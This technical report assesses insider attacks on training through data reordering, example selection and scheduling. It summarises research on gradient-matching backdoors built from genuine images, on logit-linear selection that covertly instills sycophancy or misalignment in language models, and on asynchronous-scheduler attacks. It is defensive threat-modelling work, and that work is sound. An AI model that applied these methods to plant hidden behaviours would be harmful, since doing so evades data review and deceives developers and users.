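Experiments with four sorting rules can't rule out a cleverer fifth. Mathematicians approach the problem from the other end and ask what the worst possible order could do. Das, Schölkopf and Muehlebach (2022), in *Sampling without Replacement Leads to Faster Rates in Finite-Sum Minimax Optimization*, imagine an adversary with unlimited computing power who knows the loss function of every example and the solution itself, and who picks a new order for each epoch. They call this adversarial shuffling. For smooth problems with one well-defined solution, the squared distance from that solution after $T$ epochs on $n$ examples shrinks at these rates, once $T$ is large enough:

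$$\text{random: } \tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{nT^2}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{adversarial: } \tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{T^2}\right)$$

The symbol $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. Even the all-knowing adversary can't stop training from converging, but the bound on the squared error is $n$ times larger after the same number of epochs. Because the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/T^2$, matching the bound for honest ordering takes about $\sqrt n$ times as many epochs, or roughly 224 times as many for 50,000 examples. This factor compares worst cases and doesn't predict the slowdown in any particular run. The adversary's bound also applies to a developer who never shuffles.

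Step size probably explains much of why the image models ended up performing no better than chance despite the proof of convergence. The proof requires a learning rate that shrinks as the dataset grows, so that the parameters barely move within an epoch. In the two-batch example, where the true minimum is −0.6, a repeated order leaves the parameter at −0.74 when the rate is 0.1 and at −0.61 when it is 0.01. Batch normalisation breaks another of the proof's assumptions, because it makes an example's loss depend on the rest of its batch. Das and colleagues present their result as a theoretical justification of the earlier experiments, which slightly overstates it, because the result supports the slowdown but doesn't explain the collapse.

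*Characterizing & Finding Good Data Orderings for Fast Convergence of Sequential Gradient Methods* (Mohtashami, Stich and Jaggi, 2022) drops the requirement of a single solution and measures how good or bad a given order is. The measure is based on how far the running sum of the gradients, taken in order, strays from what the full-data gradient would have produced. Suppose half the examples pull the parameter left and half pull it right with equal strength $\sigma$. Alternating between them keeps the square of the largest deviation at $\sigma^2$. Putting all the left-pulling examples first lets it grow to $n^2\sigma^2/4$, and a random order makes it proportional to $n\sigma^2$. In the paper's convergence bounds, the worst order again needs about $\sqrt n$ times as many epochs as a random one.

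So random order isn't the best. Mohtashami and colleagues also built a method that searches for good orders, and in some CIFAR-10 settings it beat random reshuffling by more than 14 per cent in accuracy. Engineers therefore have honest reasons to want control over the order, and an insider could give the same reasons.

Large language models are often trained in a single pass through their data. These bounds compare rates over many epochs, so they are almost no help for single-pass training.

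### A hundred digits at the front

The MNIST study by Li and colleagues, which appeared in September 2026, seems to be the only later test of a pure ordering attack. Its attack exploits a different weakness, which comes from the ReLU units that many networks use. A ReLU outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If its input is negative for every example, it passes back no gradient and can permanently stop learning. The attacker takes a pool of 5,000 images and moves the ones that push one layer's weights downwards to the front.

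With 100 images placed first, accuracy after five epochs fell from 95.93 to 95.04 per cent, or 89 more mistakes on a test set of 10,000 images. The effect is modest, but the attacker chose the positions of only one image in 600.

The runs with shorter prefixes make even that figure look uncertain. The model finished 0.54 points below the clean one with a prefix of twenty images, but only 0.26 points below with fifty. After the first epoch, the model with twenty was slightly ahead of the clean one. Each condition was run once, with one seed, so Li and colleagues make no claim of statistical significance. Several more seeds, and some runs with 100 randomly chosen images at the front, would show whether the attack does more harm than chance would.

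Light Blue Touchpaper, a Cambridge security group's blog, makes a much bolder claim about early examples. Its summary of the 2021 attack suggests that someone could make a credit-scoring model secretly sexist by starting its training on ten rich men and ten poor women from an otherwise representative dataset. None of the experiments by Shumailov and colleagues tests this. Li and colleagues came closest, but they measured overall accuracy after a harmful start, not bias.

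### Evidence from language models

Nobody appears to have published a test in which an attacker who controls only the order of the data tries to damage a transformer language model. The AGNews classifier handles text, but it is far simpler than a transformer. There is, however, a fair amount of evidence on how much order matters when nobody is attacking.

Repeating a run with a new seed gives some evidence of how much harm changing the order alone can do. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five training runs of a 300-million-parameter model that differed only in data order. Their final losses had a standard deviation of 0.0072, compared with 0.0076 when only the initial parameters changed. If such results follow a bell curve, the worst of 1,000 random orders would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, a loss difference of 0.023. An insider who could only choose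 the seed would therefore gain little in a run like this one.

Larger runs also look stable on average. A three-billion-parameter model in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) scored 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of tests when new seeds changed both its initial parameters and its data order. Its score on a grammar test varied more, by 1.6 points.

Average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 training runs of small language models, ten with different random seeds at each of five sizes. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but on individual multiple-choice questions, agreement between two seeds settled at about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the ten runs at the largest size, 410 million parameters, were outliers with spikes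 in their loss. A spike is weak evidence of sabotage because spikes also occur in runs that nobody sabotaged.

In the *PolyPythias* runs, the seed changed both the initial parameters and the batches. A later analysis of related runs, *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), suggests that data order may cause somewhat more of the variation than initialisation does, at least in which kinds of text influence the model at each stage. But *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark scores of 1.3-billion-parameter models varied substantially when only the initial parameters changed. So an investigator can't conclude that somebody tampered with the data order just because a model scores a few points lower on one benchmark.

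Seed experiments bound what an insider can do by picking a seed, but they can't show what a deliberately sorted stream would do, because practically every random order is well mixed.

In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens. They used the same samples each time, either shuffled or fully sorted by a property of the text, such as the variety of verbs or how common the words are. This sorting is what this report calls reshuffling, on a very large scale, and the models did not collapse. Sorting by verb variety kept the smaller models more stable late in training than random order did. The differences shrank as the models grew and were small at 1 billion parameters.

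This is the best available reason to doubt that the CIFAR-10 collapse would carry over to language models. Verb variety correlated at 0.76 with how hard the samples were for trained models, so sorting by it is roughly the same as the low-to-high rule that reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to chance. The match is loose because the attacker in the image experiments ranked the data again every epoch as the model changed, while Elgaar and Amiri sorted once, for a single pass, and intended no harm.

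The results on individual skills are less comforting. Models trained on data sorted by word frequency scored about 14 points lower than models trained in random order at judging grammar with superlative quantifiers (phrases such as "at least three"), averaged across sizes up to 410 million parameters. That sort also put much of the computer code early and general web text late, so the cause may be when the models saw each topic rather than word frequency itself. Sorting by verb variety raised scores on one type of question by about 9 points on average, but gave no benefit at 410 million parameters. Most other skills barely changed. An insider who wants narrow damage might be content with an effect like the drop in grammar scores, if they could predict it.

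Other work shows that order can help or harm a language model without any change to its data. In *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), models trained on an ordered selection of text beat models trained on the same selection shuffled. *Fresh in memory* (2025) found that a language model's internal activations encode how recently it trained on something, so order affects the model's internals even where performance looks normal. Order can also help a different attacker, one who poisons the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the position of poisoned examples within fine-tuning changes how well they work.

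Small fine-tuning runs seem to be the most sensitive to order. *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples* (2026) reports fine-tuning a model on ten orderings of each of ten small sets of translations. With sets of 100 or 500 examples, shuffling alone caused a large share of the variation in quality. An insider who can pick the seed of such a run and has time to try several may have a useful degree of control.

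### An estimate for the loader engineer

The customer-service model is presumably a transformer without batch normalisation, which makes a collapse like the one on CIFAR-10 unlikely, though no experiment rules it out. Reordering honestly drawn batches of 64 probably does very little. Reshuffling is harder to judge because the engineer wants to worsen only the answers about refunds. The closest evidence is a 14-point loss on one grammatical skill in much smaller models.

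The company can replace much of this guesswork with its own measurements. It could fine-tune the model with five or so randomly chosen seeds and record how much the refund score varies. It could then repeat the run with the conversations sorted in four ways: refunds first, refunds last, loss ascending and loss descending. If every sorted run scores within the range of the random seeds, crude reshuffling is a minor threat to this model. If one of them lowers the refund score by ten points, the company should assume that a skilled insider could lower it by at least that much, because these orders take no skill to find.

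## Estimating the harm from choosing which existing examples are used

The customer-service company's loader engineer can change the order of conversations and, if nobody counts how often each one is delivered, can also repeat some and leave others out. A colleague on the data team has even more power, because that team decides which conversations enter the training set. Both insiders handle only genuine records, and both can exploit the way each batch updates the model using the average of its examples' gradients.

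Suppose a model has two parameters. One training example moves them by (3, 0) and another by (−1, 2), so a batch containing both moves them by the average, (1, 1). Neither example alone moves them in that direction, and a reviewer who checks examples one at a time has no reason to object to either.

Two groups have built attacks that use this arithmetic. Shumailov and colleagues fill a few batches with real images chosen to imitate a poisoned batch. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) choose a language model's whole training set so that the model behaves as if it had received an instruction that appears nowhere in the data.

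### Imitating a poisoned batch with genuine images

The images that a data poisoner adds to plant a backdoor affect the model only through the gradient they produce. An insider with the power of replacement can't add them, but can work out what their gradient would have been and search the real dataset for a batch with nearly the same one. Shumailov and colleagues write the search as

$$\min_{X \subset \text{dataset}} \big\| \nabla \hat L(\hat X, \theta_k) - \nabla \hat L(X, \theta_k) \big\|,$$

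where $\hat X$ is the poisoned batch, which never enters training, and $X$ is a batch of genuine images with their correct labels. If the difference is small, the update moves the parameters almost as far, and in almost the same direction, as the poisoned batch would have done. Every image still matches its hash.

This works only if the natural gradients vary in the right directions. Shumailov and colleagues express the condition through the covariance matrix of the gradients, which records how much each entry varies between batches and how the entries vary together. The matrix has to be non-singular, meaning that the gradients vary at least a little in every direction. In their counterexample, every natural gradient has the form (x, 2x). These gradients and their averages all lie on one line, so no selection can produce (1, 1), however large the dataset. If the absolute errors in the two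 entries are added, the closest match is (0.5, 1), which is off by 0.5.

Large networks don't meet this condition. The gradients of $n$ images can vary in at most $n-1$ independent directions. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, while VGG16, the image network in the backdoor experiments, has more than 14 million parameters. The attack must therefore rely on the weaker condition that the part of the poisoned gradient which creates the backdoor lies mostly within the directions that natural images cover. No theorem guarantees this, and it may well hold for one trigger but not another.

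Even when a match exists, finding it can take a long search. Take the simplest case, a single parameter, and suppose batch gradients follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. To come within $\epsilon$ of a target gradient $g$ with probability $1-p$, an attacker who draws batches at random needs about

$$n \approx \frac{\ln p}{\ln\!\big[1 - \tfrac{2\epsilon}{\sigma}\, f\big(\tfrac{g-\mu}{\sigma}\big)\big]}$$

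draws, where $f$ is the height of the standard bell curve. With $\epsilon$ at a tenth of $\sigma$ and a 95 per cent chance of success, a target at the mean takes about 36 draws, and a target three standard deviations away takes about 3,400. Doubling the batch size averages out more of the variation, which leaves that second target 4.2 standard deviations away and raises the number of draws to about 215,000.

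Shumailov and colleagues sampled 300 random batches to find a match, so for a model with millions of parameters their matches must have been rough. They also argue that the attack works better as datasets grow. That is plausible for an attacker who searches the extra data cleverly, but one who draws 300 batches at random gains little from a bigger pool.

### How well the backdoors worked

The experiments used two triggers on CIFAR-10: a flag-like pattern that spans the whole image and a set of nine white lines that clears the top part. Each affects 30 per cent of the image, so neither is subtle. The table gives the percentage of triggered test images that the model assigned to the attacker's target class, with the standard deviation across target classes after the ± sign.

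| Training data and attacker's access | Batches of 32 | Batches of 64 | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine images, no attack | 10.9 ± 1.5 | 9.8 ± 1.3 | 10.0 ± 2.3 |
| Altered images | 99.7 ± 0.2 | 99.6 ± 0.2 | 99.7 ± 0.4 |
| Genuine images, flag, white-box | 91.0 ± 13.0 | 77.1 ± 17.0 | 69.5 ± 20.7 |
| Genuine images, flag, black-box | 56.3 ± 19.6 | 48.8 ± 23.3 | 68.1 ± 18.6 |
| Genuine images, lines, white-box | 33.9 ± 7.4 | 25.0 ± 3.8 | 21.8 ± 4.5 |
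| Genuine images, lines, black-box | 17.6 ± 3.7 | 16.6 ± 4.8 | 16.2 ± 4.0 |

Chance would give about 10 per cent, so the flag backdoor clearly worked. At its best, it worked nearly as well as ordinary poisoning. The white-box results get worse as the batches get larger, which fits the argument about search. The black-box results don't follow that pattern, but their spreads are so wide that the differences between batch sizes mean little.

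The line trigger did much worse, raising the figure from about 10 per cent to between 16 and 18 per cent with black-box access. Shumailov and colleagues say an attacker can introduce "arbitrary behaviors" using natural data, but their results for the line trigger count against that. The behaviors an insider can plant seem to depend heavily on which gradients natural images can approximate.

The spread across target classes matters to a threat model as much as the average does. An average of 49 per cent with a standard deviation of 23 points means that the backdoor worked well for some classes and badly for others. An insider who needs one particular class may therefore fail, while one who would accept any class can expect to do better than the average. Because of this second case, a defender should look at the top of the range.

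An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss all of this. In the flag experiments, accuracy on clean images stayed within about 2 points of the untouched model's, and it was higher in four of the six settings. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that learning continues as normal because the attack batches contain only natural images.

The paper is inconsistent about how many attack batches it used. The main text describes up to 20 for every 50,000 images over ten epochs, followed by 80 more. With batches of 32, that is up to 8,960 image slots in a run of half a million, or nearly 2 per cent. The caption to the results describes ten epochs of normal training followed by ten attack batches, which is 320 slots, or 0.06 per cent. Shumailov and colleagues add that most models needed only three to five attack batches.

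An exact count of deliveries would expose either version, but a check that tolerates a deviation of 2 per cent would miss both. Counts are also harder to interpret when a run stops partway through an epoch, because unequal counts are then normal.

The paper's results table labels these attacks "only reordered natural data", although they depend on replacement. A reader who takes the label literally might conclude that an insider who can only reorder batches could plant this backdoor, but the experiments don't support that.

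In a smaller experiment, the attacker targeted a single image instead of a trigger. After ten clean epochs, the attacker supplied 95 batches of genuine images selected to make the model misclassify one randomly chosen image. Three networks misclassified it within about ten batches, and VGG16 took about 50. The models lost at most 10 per cent of their accuracy. A single wrong answer could be enough for an insider who wants a system to misjudge one known file or face.

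### Scoring records against a hidden instruction

Gradient matching requires the insider to track the model during training, because the best batch depends on the current parameters. The attack on language models does not require this, and the insider finishes the work before training starts.

It uses preference data, which developers commonly use to make a language model more helpful. Each record holds a prompt $p$ and two responses to it, a preferred one $r^+$ and a rejected one $r^-$. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way of training on such pairs, has the loss

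$$-\log S\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\Pr_M(r^+\mid p)}{\Pr_{0}(r^+\mid p)} - \log\frac{\Pr_M(r^-\mid p)}{\Pr_{0}(r^-\mid p)}\right]\right), \qquad S(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $M$ is the model in training and the subscript 0 marks a frozen reference model, usually the model as it was at the start. Lowering the loss makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The number $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the reference.

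Aden-Ali and colleagues call their method logit-linear selection. It starts from a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's words, such as "You really love owls." A selector model measures how strongly it favours the preferred response over the rejected one, first with the system prompt $s$ and then without it. The pair's score is the difference:

$$w = \big[\log \Pr(r^+\mid p,s) - \log \Pr(r^-\mid p,s)\big] - \big[\log \Pr(r^+\mid p) - \log \Pr(r^-\mid p)\big].$$

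Suppose a pair concerns compound interest, and the selector normally assigns the preferred answer twice the probability of the rejected one. With the owl instruction, it assigns the preferred answer three times the probability. The pair's score is $\log 3 - \log 2$, or about 0.41, even though neither answer mentions a bird. The insider keeps only the highest-scoring pairs, and a different model trains on them without ever receiving the instruction.

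Stanford's *Subliminal Effects* (2026), a set of reading-group slides, adds that the method divides each score by response length and drops negative scores. Long responses can build up large differences word by word, so without the division the selected set might consist mostly of long answers, which a reviewer could notice.

### Why weak correlations add up

Syla and Li (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, a set of lecture notes on the work, set out the theory in detail. Imagine an enormous table with a row for every possible system prompt and a column for every possible prompt and response. Each cell holds the logarithm of the probability that the model gives that response to that prompt under that system prompt. The theory assumes that this table has approximately low rank, meaning that a fairly short list of numbers for each row and each column is enough to reconstruct the cells:

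$$\log \Pr(r\mid p,s) \approx \langle \phi(s), \psi(p,r)\rangle.$$

Here $\phi(s)$ and $\psi(p,r)$ are vectors with roughly 10,000 entries, and the brackets stand for multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. If $\varnothing$ stands for an empty system prompt, then the owl instruction corresponds to a direction, $v = \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing)$. The score of a preference pair is approximately

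$$w \approx \langle v,\; \psi(p,r^+) - \psi(p,r^-)\rangle,$$

which measures how far the pair points along the owl direction.

A working hypothesis is that fine-tuning leaves the vectors for prompts and responses mostly unchanged and moves the model's default position, $\phi(\varnothing)$, in the direction of the summed training examples. If that sum points along $v$, the model would behave somewhat as if it had been given the instruction.

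A rough calculation shows how tiny correlations could have a large effect. In a space of 10,000 dimensions, a random vector of length 1 typically has a component of about 0.01, positive or negative, along any direction chosen in advance. Suppose an insider collects 10,000 pairs whose vectors each have a component of +0.01 along the owl direction. Those components add up to 100. The rest of each vector points in an unrelated direction, so these parts largely cancel, and their sum has a length of about 100, the square root of 10,000. The total therefore lies at about 45 degrees to the owl direction. If the pairs were chosen at random, the owl components would mostly cancel too, leaving about 1, and the total would be almost at right angles to the owl direction.

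With only 100 selected pairs, the two parts would have lengths of 1 and 10, and the angle would be about 84 degrees. So inspecting a small sample of the records can easily miss an effect that comes from the whole set.

Aden-Ali and colleagues expect selection to be less effective on ordinary fine-tuning datasets, which have one response per prompt, than on preference datasets, which pair a preferred response with a rejected one. The examples in an ordinary dataset often all push the model towards some other behaviour, such as answering politely, and this shared effect can outweigh the selected one. In preference data, subtracting the rejected response from the preferred one removes much of what the two have in common and leaves more varied directions to choose from.

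*Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026), a talk by one of the method's inventors, gives an informal version of the supporting theorem. The theorem assumes that the selector and the reference model are similar, that the low-rank approximation holds, and that some milder conditions are met. Under these assumptions, any model that nearly minimises the DPO loss on the selected pairs shifts its preferences in a way that correlates with the shift the system prompt would have caused. The correlation doesn't shrink towards zero, but the theorem doesn't predict how often the behaviour will appear in conversation, so a defender has to measure that experimentally.

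The low-rank assumption is based on measurements. Syla and Li cite earlier work by Golowich, Liu and Shetty, who found low-rank structure in a range of modern language models. The Stanford slides note that a transformer could in principle violate the assumption, and they leave open whether low rank or something else explains these effects. The structure is also absent from a model with random starting parameters and emerges during pre-training, the long first stage of training on general text. The theory therefore can't explain how selection affects the beginning of pre-training, when the directions it relies on don't yet exist.

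### What the selected subsets taught

Aden-Ali and colleagues worked with Tulu 2.5, a public collection of preference data for training helpful assistants. According to Shetty, the selector was a model with 7 billion parameters, the experiments kept the top 10 per cent of pairs, and the researchers removed examples directly related to the target behaviour. They tested three kinds of behaviour, always without the system prompt:

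| Behaviour | What they removed from the data | How they measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing up a particular animal | Every example that mentions the animal | Mentions of the animal in 100 answers to each of ten general questions |
| Answering in another language | Everything not in English | Answers in that language to ten general questions, 100 times each |
| Acting like an evil ruler | Examples directly related to the instruction | Answers that a language model judged to be misaligned |

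The fine-tuned models learned all three kinds of behaviour. In Shetty's example of the first kind, a model explains household budgeting sensibly, then warns the user not to forget "the elephant in the bushes", meaning a large unexpected bill.

The language result is the most convincing evidence that the effect doesn't come from a few leftover examples, because software can reliably identify text that isn't in English. The other two filters are weaker. Removing the word "elephant" leaves records about safaris and ivory. The evil ruler filter depends on someone's judgment of which examples are directly related, and a slightly domineering answer to a question about managing staff could easily survive. Some of the effect in these two cases might therefore come from meaning that a careful reader could spot, in which case a better filter would remove part of the problem.

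The insider can score examples with a different model from the one under attack. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* reports that a selected subset keeps its effect on models with different architectures, which the theory can explain if different models represent prompts and responses in roughly the same way. This is an important difference from subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from unrelated-looking data that another model wrote. The AI developer Anthropic found that subliminal learning was unreliable when the two models had different origins.

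A second group, Hu, Koyejo and Potts, has since used the method successfully in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), a paper mainly about recovering hidden traits from data. They used a selector with only 1 billion parameters to choose 25,000 of the 740,000 pairs in Tulu 2.5. One subset targeted sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and another targeted misalignment. On each subset, they trained the selector and four unrelated models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Training on the selected pairs increased the targeted trait compared with both the original model and a model trained on a random subset.

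The random subset is an essential control because any round of preference training changes a model, and some preference data makes models more agreeable no matter who selects it. Hu and colleagues compare the selected pairs with random pairs from the same pool to separate the effect of the selection from the effect of the data.

These results weaken the defence of keeping the data team away from the model, because someone who has never had access to the company's model could score the records with a small public one. Sycophancy is also a more troubling target than elephants or evil rulers, because a company would soon notice a customer-service model that expressed a wish for absolute power, but might attribute a slightly too agreeable one to ordinary training.

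### The same subset under different training methods

Whether a selected subset has any effect also depends on how the developer trains on it, which the data team may not control. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, using the owl instruction, pairs from four public preference datasets, and a 1-billion-parameter model as both selector and student.

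They compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on for each weight matrix. LoRA is popular because it needs much less memory. Wherever the owl preference transferred at all, LoRA with small add-ons transferred it more strongly than full fine-tuning did, even though LoRA limits how much the model can change. As the add-on grew, the effect weakened for some datasets and stayed about the same for others.

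The effect of $\beta$ in DPO was similarly surprising. On pairs from SHP, a collection of human preferences taken from Reddit, raising $\beta$ from 0.04 to 0.16 made the owl preference stronger in every version tested, even though a higher value keeps the model closer to the reference and so seems more cautious. At 0.02, the models wrote coherent text but hardly acquired the preference.

Feng and colleagues suggest that constraints push a model towards simple solutions. A model with plenty of freedom can fit each pair separately, but a constrained model has to find one small change that fits many pairs at once, and "behave as if somebody had asked for owls" may be such a change. Feng and colleagues expect more complicated behaviours to need more freedom, so the pattern for owls may not hold for, say, sabotaging one kind of legal advice.

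Feng and colleagues' design makes the effect look larger than an insider could count on, because for each configuration they reported results from the learning rate that produced the strongest owl preference while leaving the model coherent. An insider on the data team usually has no say in the learning rate. In parallel experiments on number sequences written by a model, they also tried choosing the rate with the lowest error on held-out data, as an honest developer might, and two of the four animal preferences then barely transferred.

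A company therefore can't rule out harm from a subset by training a trial model on it unless the trial uses the same method and settings as the real run. If the company later switches from full fine-tuning to LoRA to save money, it can no longer rely on the earlier result.

### From these experiments to a production run

All of the experiments give the insider favourable conditions, though not the same ones.

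| Experiment | Pool | What the insider controls | Training afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues, backdoors | 50,000 images | The contents of chosen batches, with the model or a surrogate to consult during the run | None after the last attack batches |
| Aden-Ali and colleagues | Tulu 2.5 preference pairs | The whole training set: the top 10 per cent of pairs | None |
| Hu and colleagues | 740,000 preference pairs | The whole training set: about 3.4 per cent of pairs | None |
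| Feng and colleagues | Four public preference datasets | The whole training set, from the top 5 per cent of positively scored pairs to all of them | None |

The share of the pool that the insider may discard is probably the most useful number for a defender. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve centred on zero. Keeping the top 3.4 per cent gives an average score of 2.2 standard deviations, and keeping the top 10 per cent gives 1.8. An insider who can drop only the lowest-scoring tenth gets an average of 0.2. This insider can still do harm, because keeping nine times as many pairs with a ninth of the average score gives the same total as keeping the top 10 per cent. But the data then also contains nine times as much ordinary content, and the published experiments concentrate on much harsher selection.

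Modern pipelines discard so much data that harsh selection doesn't look suspicious by itself. The filters and duplicate removal behind *Olmo 3*, for example, kept fewer than 4 per cent of the original pre-training documents. The selection experiments, however, cover only fine-tuning, on sets as small as 15,000 pairs. They don't show that an insider could steer a run of 6 trillion tokens in the same way. A larger pool offers more records to choose from, but the insider would also need to skew a far larger training set.

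The biggest gap in the experiments is the effect of later training. In each one, the researchers measured the model straight after the manipulated stage, but production models often go through further fine-tuning, which might weaken a planted preference or leave it intact. The experiments match fairly closely the case where a company trains on the selected data last. If a developer has several later stages, the results describe only an intermediate version of its model.

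The two attacks also differ in how much freedom the insider has. Gradient matching requires control of the sampler during training and a surrogate model that tracks the real one. The customer-service company froze its loader code at launch, so its engineer would have to choose every batch in advance from a surrogate's predicted path. The black-box attacker in the CIFAR-10 experiments had an easier task because the surrogate trained alongside the target. An enforced count of three deliveries would also stop the published backdoor attack.

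The data team is harder to constrain. Suppose it picked the 200,000 conversations from an archive of two million, the same one-in-ten ratio that Aden-Ali and colleagues used. The starting model is public, so an insider could use it as the selector. Shetty presents logit-linear selection as a possible tool for honest data selection too, and code that scores records with a language model looks much like any other quality filter. The instruction in the scoring prompt would reveal the insider's aim, so a reviewer should read that prompt as carefully as the code around it.

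The risk to the company may be lower than in these experiments for two reasons. First, its records are conversations with a single response to each message, and Aden-Ali and colleagues expect weaker effects on this type of data. Second, the goal in the threat statement is to worsen answers about refunds while leaving other topics intact, whereas the behaviours in these experiments were all general habits that showed up across unrelated questions.

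An insider on the data team could damage the answers about refunds much more easily, however, by leaving out conversations in which staff handled refunds well and keeping those in which they did it badly. The insider would only need to be able to read the archive and justify a filter, without a scoring model or a theory of low rank. The company can estimate the damage by fine-tuning once on the team's selection and several times on random selections of 200,000 conversations from the same archive, then comparing the refund scores. If the team's selection does worse than all the random ones, the company should find out which filter caused it before releasing the model to customers.

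## Estimating the harm from control of queues and scheduling

An insider who controls only scheduling decides when each worker process runs, when an update reaches the parameters, and which job gets the machines next. In some training systems this control can only delay training, but in others it can change the model.

### Training without waiting

Large training runs divide the work among many workers, each of which computes gradients on its own examples. *Advances in Asynchronous Parallel and Distributed Optimization* (Assran, Aytekin and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to combine the results. In synchronous training, all the workers finish and pool their results before any of them continues, so they always share the same parameters but must wait for the slowest worker. In asynchronous training, each worker reads the shared parameters, computes a gradient and applies its update without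 waiting for the others. A slow worker may then apply a stale update, one computed from parameters that other workers have since changed.

Suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$, which starts at 10, with a loss of $\tfrac12\theta^2$ and a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient is $\theta$, and the loss is lowest at $\theta = 0$. Two workers both read the starting value, and the scheduler then pauses one of them. The other makes 50 updates, each of which removes a tenth of the remaining distance to 0, and brings the parameter to 0.05. When the scheduler releases the paused worker, it still uses the gradient at the starting value, so it subtracts 0.1 × 10 and leaves the parameter at −0.95. The parameter was closer to 0 than that after the active worker's first 23 updates, so the late update has undone the progress of the last 27.

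### How much a hostile scheduler can slow training

Alistarh, De Sa and Konstantinov (2018), in *The Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Asynchronous Shared Memory*, use this scenario to prove a lower bound on the damage. With a learning rate of $\eta$ and a delay of $\tau$ updates, the distance from the best value changes by these factors:

$$\text{without the late update: } (1-\eta)^\tau \qquad\qquad \text{with it: } (1-\eta)^\tau - \eta$$

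As the delay grows, the left-hand factor shrinks towards zero, but the right-hand one passes through zero and settles near $-\eta$. Once the delay is long enough, the slowdown is at least

$$\tau\,\frac{\log(1-\eta)}{\log(\eta/2)},$$

which is proportional to the delay. In the example, a scheduler who repeats the trick with a delay of 50 updates makes training about 2.3 times slower. Delays of 100 and 200 make it 4.6 and 9.2 times slower.

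A smaller learning rate protects against delay but slows training. At a rate of 0.01, the proof requires a delay of more than 500 updates, compared with 29 at a rate of 0.1, and a delay of 50 does no harm in the example. But at the smaller rate, the parameter is still at about 6 after 50 updates.

For convex problems, which have no misleading local minima, Alistarh and colleagues also prove that a suitably reduced learning rate limits the slowdown to roughly $\sqrt{\tau_{\max} n}$, where $\tau_{\max}$ is the longest delay and $n$ is the number of workers. With 10 workers and a longest delay of 1,000 updates, the limit is a factor of about 100 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants. A paused worker produces no other updates, so a scheduler can delay a few updates for a long time or many updates briefly, but can't delay many for a long time.

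Other theoretical work suggests that long delays may do less harm. *Asynchronous SGD Beats Minibatch SGD Under Arbitrary Delays* (2022) gives the example of a fast machine that makes a million updates while a slow one makes just one. The slow machine's gradient is a million updates old, but nearly all the others are fresh, so training should go well. Real delays can be similarly uneven. *Asynchronous Iterations in Optimization* (2021) cites measurements from a system with 40 workers in which the longest delay was 1,200 updates and the average was 40.

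A few very late updates do little harm if training continues long enough for the model to recover. A hostile scheduler can prevent that recovery by releasing the updates just before the run ends.

### An attack on a protected training run

*Game of Threads* (Sanchez Vicarte, Schreiber and colleagues, 2020) showed how such timing could ruin a model or bias it. The victim is a customer who rents a cloud machine but doesn't trust its operator, and so trains inside a trusted execution environment, hardware that shields a program from whoever runs the machine. In the version studied, Intel's SGX, the operating system can't read or alter the program's protected memory, and the customer can verify that the right code and data went in. These checks defeat ordinary data poisoning.

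Under SGX, the operating system still decides when each of the program's workers runs. If the program is asynchronous, its result depends on the order in which workers finish, so the operator can change the model by pausing workers, while every check on code and data still passes. Pausing a worker in a synchronous program only makes the run take longer.

The simplest of their three attacks exploits the drop in the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 during training. A worker that the operating system pauses early and wakes near the end may still use the old rate, which makes its update 100 times too large. Reducing the rate therefore protects a run only if late workers reduce it too. In Alistarh and colleagues' full algorithm, the software applies an update only in the epoch that produced it, which should block this attack.

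A more selective attack biases the model towards one class. Random batches sometimes contain an unusually large share of one class, and the operating system can pause a worker that has just drawn such a batch. The attacker doesn't need to control the sampler, because they can wait for an honest shuffle to produce the right batch. To recognise it, they must know the labels and either the seed or which images the program is reading. SGX doesn't hide the program's memory access pattern, and the public PyTorch code that Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues attacked used a constant seed.

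The remaining attack works without an outdated learning rate. Many workers compute gradients from the same parameters on similarly skewed batches, and the operating system then releases the workers together so that their small updates add up.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested the attacks on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, the same network and photographs used in the reordering experiments. The model normally classified more than 90 per cent of test images correctly, but a few oversized updates could reduce its accuracy to that of an untrained model. The table shows how often the model chose the attacker's class after the selective attack, for three target classes. Without the attack, a model chooses each class about 10 per cent of the time.

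| Batch size | Target class's share of the batch | Workers paused | How often the model chose the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 40% | 1 | 23.1%, 37.3%, 36.4% |
| 64 | 30% | 2 | 32.9%, 26.4%, 36.6% |
| 128 | 20% | 4 | 11.1%, 16.7%, 17.3% |

These are averages over ten runs. The paper's headline figure is a bias of up to about 40 per cent. With batches of 128, large skews are rare and the attack had much less effect.

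The selective attack would be hard to hide. The test images are evenly divided among ten classes, so a model that assigns 37 per cent of them to one class must get at least 27 per cent wrong, which limits its accuracy to 73 per cent. Its performance drop ratio would be about 0.8 at best, far below the minimum of 0.99 in the loader engineer's threat statement. The attack therefore mainly threatens customers who don't test what they receive.

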